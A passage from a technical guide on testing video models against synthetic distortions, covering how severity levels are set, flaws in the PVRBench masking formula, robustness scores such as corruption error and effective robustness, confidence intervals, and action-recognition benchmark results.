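Shrinking a frame after distorting it can weaken the distortion. Suppose software shrinks a frame from 1,120 to 224 pixels across by averaging blocks of five by five pixels. Averaging 25 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by five. Level 4 noise in MLVP has a standard deviation of 0.26 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator adds this noise before shrinking the frame, its standard deviation falls to 0.052, below the 0.08 of level 1. The same shrinking reduces a blur radius from 10 pixels to 2.

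The effect of dropping frames depends just as much on whether it happens before or after sampling. *MATA* (Singh and Chhipa, 2026) describes an action-recognition model that takes 8 frames per video. Dropping every other frame of a ten-second video before sampling it evenly shifts those 8 frames by at most about a thirtieth of a second, which hardly affects the model. Dropping every other frame after sampling removes half of the model's input.

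Encoding after sampling is also unrealistic. If the software samples 32 frames from a ten-second video, the frames are about a third of a second apart, so the encoder can reuse much less between them than it could between frames of the original.

A distortion should be applied at the point in the processing path where the fault arises. The clean and distorted clips should then go through the same remaining steps, because resizing can itself be a distortion. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about still images in 133 distorted settings. Resampling and geometric warps did the most damage, lowering scores by up to 34 percentage points. If only the distorted clips go through an extra resize, the evaluator may attribute a loss to fog when the resizing caused it.

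Results at one resolution may not hold at another. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) reports that robustness on 32×32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### The PVRBench generator

He, Boo and Yoon (2026), in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, describe a more elaborate generator. They used it to build PVRBench, a set of more than 9,000 distorted videos with questions about them. The published method has five steps:

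1. Pick one of four styles at random: weather, lighting, camera motion or occlusion.
2. For each frame fₜ, make a binary map Bₜ, with a 1 at every pixel to distort and a 0 at every pixel to leave clean.
3. Make an intensity map Cₜ, with a number between 0 and 1 at each pixel for the strength of the effect, such as the depth of a shadow.
4. Multiply the two maps pixel by pixel to get a mask, Pₜ = Bₜ ⊙ Cₜ.
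5. Multiply the frame by the mask, giving fₜ ⊙ Pₜ.

The masks change smoothly from frame to frame, so the effects do not flicker. The software can use depth to lay them out, for instance by putting an obstruction at a plausible place in the foreground. It also adapts the effect to the scene, so that rain in a driving video looks like water on a windscreen. For the benchmark, He and colleagues generate the masks once and keep them fixed for each video, so that every model is tested on the same distortions.

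Step 5 cannot be right as literally written. A clean pixel has a 0 in the binary map, so its mask value is 0, and multiplying by that value turns the pixel black. A pixel marked for distortion at an intensity of 0.5 loses only half its brightness. Multiplying by 1 − Pₜ instead would leave clean pixels unchanged and darken the others.

Even then, multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can only darken a picture. That suits shadow, dusk and black obstructions, but fog and glare add light. A common formula for fog, the Koschmieder model, which Oei and colleagues use, has two terms:

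foggy brightness = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of the object without fog, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. For example, a dark car with J = 0.1, in fog with A = 0.9 and β = 0.02 per metre, appears at a brightness of 0.25 at 10 metres and 0.79 at 100 metres. The mask would need values of 2.5 and 7.9 to produce the same result by multiplication.

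The same two-term form covers most of the cases:

distorted frame = fₜ ⊙ (1 − Pₜ) + a ⊙ Pₜ

Here a is the colour of the added layer: black for shadow, grey for fog, white for glare. Blur and camera movement still do not fit, because they mix or move pixels and this formula treats each pixel separately. PVRBench includes fog, overexposure and camera rotation, so its software presumably does more than the published equation, and anyone reusing PVRBench should inspect the clips.

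Depth-dependent effects such as fog also need a depth for every pixel. Oei and colleagues estimate it from two cameras side by side. The depth of a point is the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by how far the point shifts between the two pictures. With a single camera, the software has to estimate depth from the picture, and a wrong estimate gives the fog the wrong density.

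### Shuffled frames

The full PVRBench formula also shuffles the frames. It pairs mask Pₜ with frame f_π(t), where π is a random permutation, so the rain falls smoothly while the scene behind it plays out of order. If the software computed the mask from the depths in frame t, the mask now covers a different frame and no longer matches its depths.

Whether shuffling preserves the answer depends on the question. PVRBench takes its indoor questions from VSI-Bench, an existing test of spatial reasoning. About 21 per cent of those ask for the size of an object, which is the same whatever the frame order. Another 11 per cent ask in what order objects appear, so shuffling changes the answer. The outdoor questions come from drone videos, and the largest group, 23 per cent, asks for the drone's next control action. The answer depends on the drone's current position, which a viewer cannot tell from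 shuffled frames.

He and colleagues present the shuffle as part of their training method, where scrambled clips may help even if the question no longer makes sense. They refer to the same formula when they describe the benchmark's masks, so a user should check whether the test clips are in order. If they are not, order-dependent questions need new answers or should be removed.

MLVP has a milder version, which trims the video, cuts it into chunks and rearranges them. Neighbouring chunks swap places at the lowest severity level, and the order is fully random at the highest. Zhang and colleagues say this simulates lost and late packets. Video players normally put late packets back in order or skip them, so viewers are more likely to see a freeze or a gap than scenes in the wrong order.

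### Where the five levels come from

The scale from 1 to 5 comes from ImageNet-C, a set of distorted photographs. The 2018 paper on surface variations first described the set, with 15 types of distortion at five levels each. Later benchmarks cite the 2019 version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, by Hendrycks and Dietterich. It uses levels because distortions occur at varying intensities. That justifies testing several strengths of blur, but it does not make level 3 blur as severe as level 3 rain.

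Later benchmarks often copied the settings along with the scale. MLVP and the optical-flow benchmark by Yi, Shi and colleagues use the same five noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. MLVP took its values from a benchmark for still images.

The next table lists all twelve MLVP distortions. The scores are the percentage of 1,000 videos for which CLIP4Clip, a retrieval model, ranked the right description first.

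| Distortion | Setting, from level 1 to level 5 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 17.8 |
| Impulse noise | 3% to 27% of pixels turned black or white | 26.8 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fog | Fog strength 1.5 to 3 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Snow | Seven settings for flakes, blur and blending | 29.6 | 21.2 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
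| Elastic distortion | Three settings for a fixed warp | 39.0 | 25.9 | 36.5 | 28.9 |
| H.264 compression | 500 to 25 kilobits per second | 42.0 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Motion blur | Blur width 5 to 13 pixels in still areas, 9 to 25 in moving ones | 39.2 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
| Defocus | Blur radius 3 to 10 pixels, doubled in moving areas | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Main object hidden | Black rectangle, 30% to 80% of the object's area | 34.9 | 31.9 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
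| Style transfer | 20% to 100% of an artwork's style | 28.6 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Event insertion | Similar clip spliced in, ratio 30% to 70% | 37.6 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| Temporal scrambling | Adjacent swaps to full shuffle, after trimming | 39.0 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 34.2 |

At level 3, scores range from 14.8 for impulse noise to 40.7 for compression. Compression at level 4 does less harm than defocus at level 1. A level 3 average therefore combines results from very mild and very severe distortions.

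Even within one distortion, a higher level is not always more severe. Elastic distortion is much harder at level 2 than at level 3, probably because the part of the warp that shifts and stretches the whole frame drops from about 49 pixels to 5 in the published settings. For temporal scrambling, the listed settings keep 60 per cent of the video at level 1 and 95 per cent at level 5, so the clip loses less footage as its order gets worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scales do not rise steadily and need better calibration.

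Saxena and colleagues found the same mismatch with still images. The lowest level of glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered nine models' average score on one question set by 8.1 percentage points, while the highest level of darkening lowered it by 1.6.

Using such scores to even out the levels, so that level 3 always lowers a reference model's score by ten points, builds that model's weaknesses into the scale. If the reference model handles fog badly, level 3 fog will be thin, and the test won't show that another model copes well with thick fog. Severity therefore has to be measured independently of the models under test.

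### Physical units, picture similarity and human performance

Physical units are often the best choice for setting severity. An operator can log the packet-loss rate or the share of dropped frames, then find the expected accuracy from a test at the same rate. For compression, the natural unit is the encoder's own quality setting. Yi, Shi and colleagues use values of 23, 30, 37, 44 and 51, where 51 is the worst quality that H.264 normally allows. Their bit-error levels are less useful because they run from 50 million down to 5 million on FFmpeg's own scale, and an operator would have to convert them into an error rate before comparing them with a real link.

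When severity is set by the number of damaged frames, each level should keep the damaged frames from the level below and add more. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for software that removes objects from video, does this for each video, so a clip with eight damaged frames includes the four from the level below. This prevents an unlucky draw of frames from making the lower level harder than the higher one.

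Physical units do not make different distortions comparable, so some benchmarks use a measure of picture similarity instead. Oei and colleagues adjust each distortion until its SSIM score, which is 1 for identical pictures, falls to about 0.7. For noise they lower the target to about 0.2, because SSIM reacts more to noise than to blur and a single target would have produced effects of visibly different strength. They use only one severity level per distortion because a single model's output on all twenty distortions already fills 2.1 terabytes.

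Yi, Shi and colleagues use such measures only to check that each distortion gets worse from one level to the next. Three measures and four steps between levels give twelve comparisons for each scale. The four scales they designed themselves passed all twelve, and most of the twenty they borrowed passed at least nine. They state that this check does not make the levels equally severe across distortions.

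The remaining option is to set severity levels by how well people do the task, which none of these benchmarks does. Oei and colleagues come closest because they used a perceptual study to validate their chosen strengths, but judging how distorted a picture looks is different from answering a question about it.

To calibrate severity this way, the evaluator would show people clips at about six strengths of each distortion, without showing anyone the same scene twice, and ask them the same question as the model. Level 3 could then be the strength at which human accuracy falls to 90 per cent. With 200 answers per strength, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and twelve distortions would take 14,400 answers. The method fails when people cannot do the task even on clean clips, as with forgeries that leave only invisible traces. For those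 tasks, physical units are the only sensible scale.

### Checks before scoring

Some clips will be too damaged for anyone to answer questions about them. *SwordBench* (2026), a still-image benchmark, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. Dropping a whole level may discard usable clips, since fog at level 5 may be readable when noise is not. The evaluator can instead use the human check of each family to exclude unanswerable clips before scoring any model, and report the number excluded. The checkers should see the same frames that the model receives, because a person who watches the full high-definition video may answer from details that sampling and resizing removed.

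A language model is a poor substitute for these people. He et al. use one during training to judge whether a distorted video still contains enough information. In a test, a model that handles fog poorly would label the foggy clips unanswerable, which would remove evidence of a weakness that the tested models may share.

Every model must receive identical clips. Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) for each image, so distorting an image at a given severity always produces the same result. A fixed seed is not enough for video, because a new version of the encoder can produce different frames from the same settings. The evaluator should therefore store the clips along with the seeds, settings and software versions. Zhang and colleagues could not compare their results with the earlier retrieval benchmark because its code and data were no longer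 available.

Distorted clips must be stored losslessly, because saving a noisy clip as ordinary H.264 smooths away some of the noise and adds compression artifacts. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels takes 2.4 megabytes uncompressed, so 1,000 clips in 60 versions each need about 145 gigabytes.

Finally, damaged files sometimes fail to open, and scoring software may skip them without a warning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are unreadable and the model is right on 720 of the rest. Its accuracy is 80 per cent on the readable clips, but the whole system is right on only 72 per cent of all clips. The evaluator should report both figures, because the first describes the model and the second describes what a user would experience. The evaluator should also count partly readable files. When the decoder returns too few frames, the MLVP software repeats the last one to fill the clip, and unless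 this is recorded, a clip padded with a frozen picture is treated as a complete video.

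## Scoring robustness and comparing models

The evaluator runs every model on the clean and distorted clips. With twelve distortion families at five severities, each model has sixty accuracies on distorted clips and one on clean clips. Reducing these to one or two scores makes models easier to compare, but the choice of score can change which model ranks highest.

### Mean accuracy, drop and retained accuracy

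Let A₀ be clean accuracy and A(k, l) the accuracy on family k at severity level l, with K families and L levels. The mean distorted accuracy is

M = (1 / KL) Σₖ Σₗ A(k, l)

Yi and colleagues rank models by this estimate of the average robustness R, which gives every family and level equal weight. Pooling all the clips gives a slightly different figure when families differ in size, because larger families count for more. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about degraded video, has about 2,250 questions for each driving distortion and 2,940 for each of the others. One model loses 8.5 points when the questions are pooled and 8.3 when the twelve families are weighted equally.

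Two other scores compare M with clean accuracy:

drop = A₀ − M

retained accuracy = M / A₀

The drop is the number of extra errors that distortion causes per hundred clips. Retained accuracy is the share of clean accuracy that remains. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, use both under other names. Their "relative robustness" is retained accuracy, and their "absolute robustness" is 1 minus the drop divided by 100. On noisy clips from Something-Something, the SlowFast model scored 0.51 for absolute robustness and 0.22 for relative robustness, which together imply that its accuracy fell from about 63 per cent to about 14. The absolute score alone could be misread as meaning that half its performance survived.

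A model that gives every video the same label has an accuracy drop of zero and retains 100 per cent of its accuracy under distortion. Reports should therefore include the clean and distorted accuracies alongside either score.

### Error relative to a reference model

Some distortions are harder than others for every model. Corruption error allows for this by dividing a model's error rate on each family by that of a reference model:

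corruption error = (1 / K) Σₖ E(k) / E_ref(k)

E(k) is the model's error rate on family k, averaged over severities, and E_ref(k) is the reference model's. DeepBench reports this relative error with CLIP as the reference. The reference model itself scores 1, often written as 100.

A variant, relative corruption error, compares the increases in error instead:

relative corruption error = (1 / K) Σₖ [E(k) − E₀] / [E_ref(k) − E_ref,₀]

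Here E₀ and E_ref,₀ are the two models' error rates on clean clips. The variant can give strange results, as Singh and Chhipa's action-recognition figures show. They tested three models on five distortions of diving videos, with five possible labels per clip. The first five rows are taken or derived directly from their results, and the last row applies the variant to the same data.

| | Task-Adapter++ (reference) | D²ST | MATA |
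|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 45.8% | 73.8% | 80.1% |
| Mean distorted accuracy | 38.9% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| Drop in points | 6.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Retained accuracy | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Corruption error | 100 | 57.5 | 44.3 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 168 | 134 |

MATA is the most accurate model on clean clips and on every distortion, yet its relative corruption error is a third worse than the reference model's. Nearly all of this gap comes from dropped frames, which lower the reference model's accuracy by 1.7 points and MATA's by 5.9, a ratio of 3.5. Without that family of distortions, MATA's score would be 80, better than the reference. When a distortion barely affects the reference model, the denominator is close to zero, and one family can then dominate the average.

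The same thing happens in the DeepBench results of Koddenbrock and colleagues. On driving images, ALIGN has a corruption error of 1.05 relative to CLIP, which is slightly worse, but a relative corruption error of 10.39, which makes it look ten times worse. On a third measure, based on changed answers, it scores 0.91, slightly better than CLIP.

### Changed answers

That third measure is based on DeepBench's flip rate, or label-flip probability, which needs no labels:

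F = E[ f(T(x, z)) ≠ f(x) ]

Dividing a model's F by the reference model's gives the mean flip rate, which is the 0.91 above.

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 clean clips. Fog turns 120 right answers into wrong ones, 30 wrong answers into right ones, and 50 wrong answers into different wrong ones. The model has changed 200 answers, so its flip rate F is 20 per cent, but its accuracy has fallen by 9 points. If the distortion doesn't change the correct answer, the drop in accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, because an unchanged answer is as right or wrong as before. An operator can therefore distort unlabelled footage and use the flip rate as an upper limit on the loss of accuracy for that footage.

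### Worst-frame accuracy

Averages over a video can hide brief failures. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, score an image classifier on its worst frame instead. They take a central frame from each video and the frames up to k places before and after it, and have people discard any that look different. The score, called pm-k for "plus or minus k", is

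pm-k accuracy = (1 / N) Σᵢ min [ f(b) = yᵢ ]

The minimum runs over all frames b kept for video i, so one wrong frame makes the whole video count as wrong. With k = 10, the frames lie within about 0.3 seconds of the centre. A standard network tuned on similar videos was right on 80.8 per cent of the central frames, but on only 65.7 per cent when scored on the worst kept frame from each video.

The number of frames, k, has a large effect on this score. If a classifier were right on 98 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 frames right in only 67 per cent of videos. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the actual drop is usually smaller, but scores with different k are still not comparable.

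For a model that takes whole clips, the evaluator can slide the clip along the video a few frames at a time and use the worst result as the score. This suits a system in which one wrong output triggers an action, such as an alarm or emergency braking, but it is too harsh for a system that averages its outputs over a second before acting.

### Masks, tracks and detectors

Evaluators usually score masks by intersection over union instead of accuracy. This is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The drop and the retained share are calculated as before. Intersection over union is much stricter for thin objects. Shifting the mask of a 10-pixel-wide instrument sideways by 2 pixels lowers the score to 8/12, or 0.67, while the same shift on an object 100 pixels wide leaves it at 0.96. If the position of the edge matters, as it may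 in surgery, the evaluator can also measure how much of the predicted outline lies within a few pixels of the true one.

A mean overlap of 0.8 can come from a model that is slightly off in every frame or from one that is perfect in 80 per cent of frames and finds nothing in the rest. Reporting the share of frames with an overlap below 0.5 distinguishes the two. The evaluator also has to decide how to score frames where the object is absent and the model correctly predicts nothing, because the overlap formula then divides zero by zero.

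Mean overlap is less informative for trackers, because a tracker that loses its target may never find it again. If half a second of fog makes it lose the target permanently, the mean depends mostly on when the fog appears in the video. Better scores are the share of videos in which the tracker loses the target, the time until it does, and how often it recovers after the distortion ends. With several targets, the evaluator should also count how often the tracker swaps their identities.

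A detector that draws boxes around objects can miss an object or report one that is not there. Average precision covers both errors by measuring what share of the detections are correct as the detector finds more of the objects. Its mean over classes is called mAP. Scoring location separately from class helps show whether misplaced boxes contribute to a drop in mAP. For one detector, Shankar and colleagues found that mAP fell from 62.8 on the central frames to 48.8 on the worst ones. When they ignored class and scored only the boxes, it still fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so the detector was also putting boxes in the wrong place.

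Forgery detectors and alarms output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. The evaluator should copy this procedure:

1. Set the threshold on clean genuine videos so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of them, such as 1 per cent.
2. Keep that threshold for all distorted videos.
3. Report the share of distorted forgeries it catches and the share of distorted genuine videos it flags.

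Many papers report only how often a detector ranks a random fake above a random real video, as in the WaveRep results. If compression raises every score by the same amount, this figure does not change, but many more genuine videos cross the threshold for being flagged as fake. A rise in false alarms from 1 to 15 per cent would mean 150,000 wrong flags per million genuine videos instead of 10,000. Choosing a new threshold for each distortion hides these extra false alarms, unless the deployed system can recognise the distortion and adjust its threshold.

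Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of genuine footage. One per cent of 200 videos is only two videos, so a threshold set on that many could easily give a false-alarm rate that differs from the intended one per cent by a factor of two or more.

### A comparison of two models

GRAPE-Bench includes several sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. The table compares the versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters across all twelve synthetic distortions.

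| Score | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.4% | 75.1% | 2B |
| Distorted accuracy | 56.0% | 63.8% | 2B |
| Drop in points | 10.4 | 11.3 | 0.8B |
| Retained accuracy | 84.3% | 85.0% | 2B |
| Retained accuracy, corrected for guessing | 74.9% | 77.4% | 2B |
| Distorted error divided by clean error | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.8B |

The smaller model loses fewer points, but its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. He, Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that low clean accuracy on their hardest questions may leave less room for a drop. The last row favours the smaller model because that model makes more errors on clean clips, so the same number of extra errors is a smaller proportional increase.

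For choosing between the two models, the second row matters most. The larger model answers 7.8 more questions per hundred correctly under distortion, and is also better on clean video. The drop in accuracy is more useful for finding a model's weaknesses. The smaller model loses fewer points than the larger one on nine of the twelve distortions, but more on a wet lens, motion blur and damaged video data.

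The fifth row allows for guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25 per cent right, and distortion cannot be expected to push it much below that. If g is the accuracy from guessing, the corrected score is

(M − g) / (A₀ − g)

For the smaller model, the corrected ratio is (56.0 − 25) / (66.4 − 25), or 74.9 per cent, and for the larger one it is (63.8 − 25) / (75.1 − 25), or 77.4 per cent. Both models now appear to lose about a quarter of their performance, compared with less than a sixth under the uncorrected ratios. The gap between their ratios also grows from 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

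A model may do better than chance without the video, because some answers are more plausible than others. A better value for g is the same model's accuracy when given only the question and options. Using this value can change how the models rank. In a hypothetical case where the smaller model got 30 per cent right without the video and the larger one 45 per cent, the corrected scores would be 71 and 62 per cent. Anyone evaluating a question-answering model should include the run without video, which takes little compute.

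### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on distorted inputs too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore ask whether a model does better than its clean accuracy predicts. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another's from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on the harder test, but they would call the first more robust.

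Their score, effective robustness, is

ρ(f) = A_dist(f) − β(A_clean(f))

where β(x) is the distorted accuracy that the trend across ordinary models predicts for a clean accuracy of x. To find the trend, they plot many models that have had no special training for robustness and fit a straight line. They first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. A positive ρ means that the model lies above the line.

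The GRAPE-Bench results allow the same calculation for the two Qwen models. Fitting the line to the other 21 models with synthetic results gives roughly

logit(distorted accuracy) = 0.87 × logit(clean accuracy) − 0.35

The line predicts 56 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, which matches its actual score. It predicts a little under 65 per cent for the larger one, about a point more than the actual 63.8. The other models typically lie 0.6 or 0.7 points from the line, so the larger Qwen is only slightly less robust than expected, if at all.

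Raw drops are also misleading because the expected drop depends on clean accuracy. The line predicts a drop of between 10 and 11 points for a model with 70 per cent clean accuracy and about 8 points for one with 88 per cent, so if the second model loses 8 points, it is only following the trend. Ranking models by their drop assumes that all of them should lose the same number of points, and ranking them by retained accuracy assumes that all should lose the same proportion. Effective robustness instead estimates the expected drop from data, which is an improvement when there are enough models to estimate it.

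The first weakness of this method is that it needs data from many models. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend to 78 ordinary image models, and few video tasks have that many. With five or six models, one unusual model can tilt the line enough to change the sign of another model's score.

There may also be no linear trend to fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives several examples, including adversarial attacks, under which ordinary models have almost no accuracy however well they do on clean images. The choice of test examples can also bend the trend. One image set in the study by Taori and colleagues contains only pictures that a particular network got wrong. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models. An evaluator who keeps only the clips that one model fails on would create the same bend.

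The prediction may depend on more than accuracy on one clean test set. If that test set resembles one model's training data more than another's, the first model's clean accuracy is inflated, and the line predicts too high an accuracy for it under distortion. For models trained on different image collections, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore compares accuracy on the harder test with accuracy on two clean test sets.

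Finally, a model with a high ρ can still have low accuracy on distorted inputs. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that an ideal model has both high effective robustness and high accuracy on the harder test. Taori and colleagues add a second score for this, the distorted accuracy of a hardened model minus that of the same model without hardening. On one set of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained image models were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without adversarial training. Their clean accuracy had fallen so far that the trend predicted very low accuracy on those frames.

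### Uncertainty

A score from a limited number of videos is an estimate. If a model is right on a share p of n independent videos, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n), and the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 89 per cent on 100 videos, this gives

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 0.061

or about 6 points either way. Two models that score 89 and 85 per cent on 100 videos may be equally good. Halving the interval takes four times as many videos. With small samples or accuracies close to 100 per cent, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which Shankar and colleagues use, is safer. For 89 out of 100 it runs from about 81 to 94 per cent.

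The formula needs independent observations, and video tests often break this rule. GRAPE-Bench asks three questions about each distorted video and takes several groups of questions from some source videos. If a video is confusing, a model may get all three questions wrong for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

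SE²_clustered = SE² + (1 / n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)

Here sᵢ,c is the score on question i about video c, s̄ is the mean score, and n is the number of questions. The extra term adds up how much scores on the same video vary together. With 300 questions about 100 videos and an accuracy of 80 per cent, treating the questions as independent gives an interval of 4.5 points either way. The interval widens to 6.4 points if scores on the same video have a correlation of 0.5, and to 7.8 points if they always agree, the same as for 100 independent questions.

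Distorted copies cause the same problem. A thousand clips in sixty distorted versions give 60,000 predictions, but still only a thousand scenes. A bootstrap deals with this and works for any of the scores above:

1. Draw source videos at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. For each one drawn, keep all its clips, questions, distortions and severities together.
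3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The interval covers new videos with the same distortions. It does not cover new distortion families, because the procedure never draws a new family.

An evaluator comparing two models should run both on the same clips and analyse the difference in their scores clip by clip. Let dᵢ be the first model's score on clip i minus the second's. For n clips, the standard error of the mean difference is √(Var(d) / n). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this is smaller than the standard error from separate samples when the two models tend to do well on the same questions.

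Suppose model A is right on 80 per cent of 500 clips and model B on 77 per cent. If the evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the difference is 3 points, give or take 5.1, and could easily be chance. Now suppose that only A is right on 6 per cent of the clips and only B is right on 3 per cent. The variance of the per-clip difference d is then 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or 0.089, and the interval shrinks to 2.6 points either way, which is just enough to conclude that A is better on this kind of clip. In the bootstrap, using the same draw of videos for both models narrows the interval in the same way.

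The two Qwen models' drops in accuracy differ by 0.9 points, which is hard to judge without the answers to individual questions. If distortion changed about 30 per cent of each model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the interval around that difference would be about 0.8 points either way if the questions were independent, and 1.4 points if each group of three counted as one. It could be wider still because some groups share a source video, or narrower if distortion makes both models fail on the same questions. The smaller model's smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust. The 7.8-point gap between the models' accuracy on distorted videos is far too large to be chance.

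Comparing many pairs of models produces false differences. With 23 models, an evaluator can compare 253 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still show a difference in about 13 of those pairs. The evaluator should first test whether the models differ at all, for instance with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, or decide in advance which few pairs to compare.

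### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference in scores may come from how someone ran the models. What to hold equal depends on the purpose. To compare network designs, the evaluator should give all models the same input, as Yi and colleagues do. To compare finished products, it makes more sense to run each one as its developer recommends and report the settings, because a user would get those settings too. The following conditions matter in either case:

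- The number of frames. Schiappa and colleagues use between 8 and 32, depending on the model. In GRAPE-Bench, one model receives at most 16 frames and the Qwen models can receive up to 768. A model with more frames has more chances to see past a short distortion.
- Resolution and file handling. For their real driving footage, He, Zhang and colleagues send most local models losslessly encoded video, but commercial models receive JPEG images at most 768 pixels across on the longer side. The extra compression could cost the commercial models some accuracy.
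- Sampling. Schiappa and colleagues use ten clips from each Kinetics video, whereas Yi and colleagues score one, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.
- The prompt and the form of the answer. Some models in GRAPE-Bench reason before answering and others reply with a single letter. Their output limits range from 16 to 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. A reply with no recognisable option counts as wrong, so the evaluator should report how many there were.
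- Numerical precision. He, Zhang and colleagues run some of the larger models with 8-bit numbers and most of the others with 16-bit ones. Lower precision saves memory but may change some answers.
- Training on the tested distortions. Yi and colleagues train every model in their main comparison on clean video only. In one experiment, Schiappa and colleagues train on some distortions at levels 1 to 3 and keep other distortions, and levels 4 and 5, for testing. A model that has practised on fog should have its fog score reported separately from its scores on held-out families. The makers of commercial models rarely publish this information, and the evaluator should then list the training exposure as unknown.

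## Testing action recognition

Two sets of benchmarks, published in 2021 and 2023, established the approach to testing action recognition under distortion. Newer models have surpassed the ones they ranked, but the disagreements between the two studies show how much a result can depend on the dataset, the training and the choice of distortions.

### Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C

Yi and colleagues built the 2021 benchmarks from 200 of the 400 classes in Kinetics and 87 of the classes in Something-Something v2 (SSv2), the dataset of simple actions with objects. They trained the models only on clean clips, then tested them on twelve distortions at five severities. Seven of the eight main models are convolutional networks, which build a description of a clip from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The eighth, TimeSformer, is a transformer, which can compare distant parts of a clip directly.

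| Model | Mini Kinetics: clean | Distorted | Retained | Mini SSV2: clean | Distorted | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4% | 56.9% | 82% | 58.2% | 45.3% | 78% |
| I3D | 70.5% | 57.7% | 82% | 58.5% | 46.1% | 79% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2% | 53.3% | 81% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 77% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 59.2% | 81% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| SlowFast | 69.2% | 54.3% | 78% | 48.7% | 36.2% | 74% |
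| X3D-M | 62.6% | 48.6% | 78% | 49.9% | 39.3% | 79% |
| TAM | 66.9% | 50.8% | 76% | 61.8% | 45.7% | 74% |
| TimeSformer | 82.2% | 71.4% | 87% | 60.5% | 49.7% | 82% |

For the first six models, the published averages on Mini SSV2-C are 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the mean of the twelve published scores, so the table gives the mean.

TimeSformer was the most accurate model on distorted clips in both datasets. On Mini Kinetics-C, its accuracy fell from 82.2 per cent on clean clips to 71.4 per cent on distorted ones, while that of TAM, which uses only the two-dimensional layers of an image network, fell from 66.9 to 50.8 per cent. On Mini SSV2-C, TAM was slightly ahead of TimeSformer on clean clips but four points behind on distorted ones. Much of that reversal came from rainy clips, of which TAM classified 19.2 per cent correctly and TimeSformer 52.2 per cent.

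Clean accuracy explains nearly all of TimeSformer's lead on Mini Kinetics-C. A trend line fitted to the other seven models, as is done for effective robustness, predicts a score of 71 per cent for a model with TimeSformer's clean accuracy, which is almost exactly what TimeSformer scored. On Mini SSV2-C, the corresponding line predicts about 46 per cent, and TimeSformer scored about three points higher. These trend lines are rough because they are based on only seven models, and TimeSformer's clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C is well outside the range of the others.

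The most harmful distortions also differed between the two datasets. Fog, low contrast and shot noise were the worst on Mini Kinetics-C, where changing the frame rate lowered scores by at most 1.9 points. On Mini SSV2-C, the same change lowered the convolutional networks' scores by 9.5 to 11.9 points and TimeSformer's by 3.4. This may be because the timing of frames matters more in SSv2, but clip length could also contribute. SSv2 clips last three to five seconds, and at 10 frames per second a three-second clip has only 30 frames, fewer than the 32 that the models take.

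### Kinetics-400P and its companions

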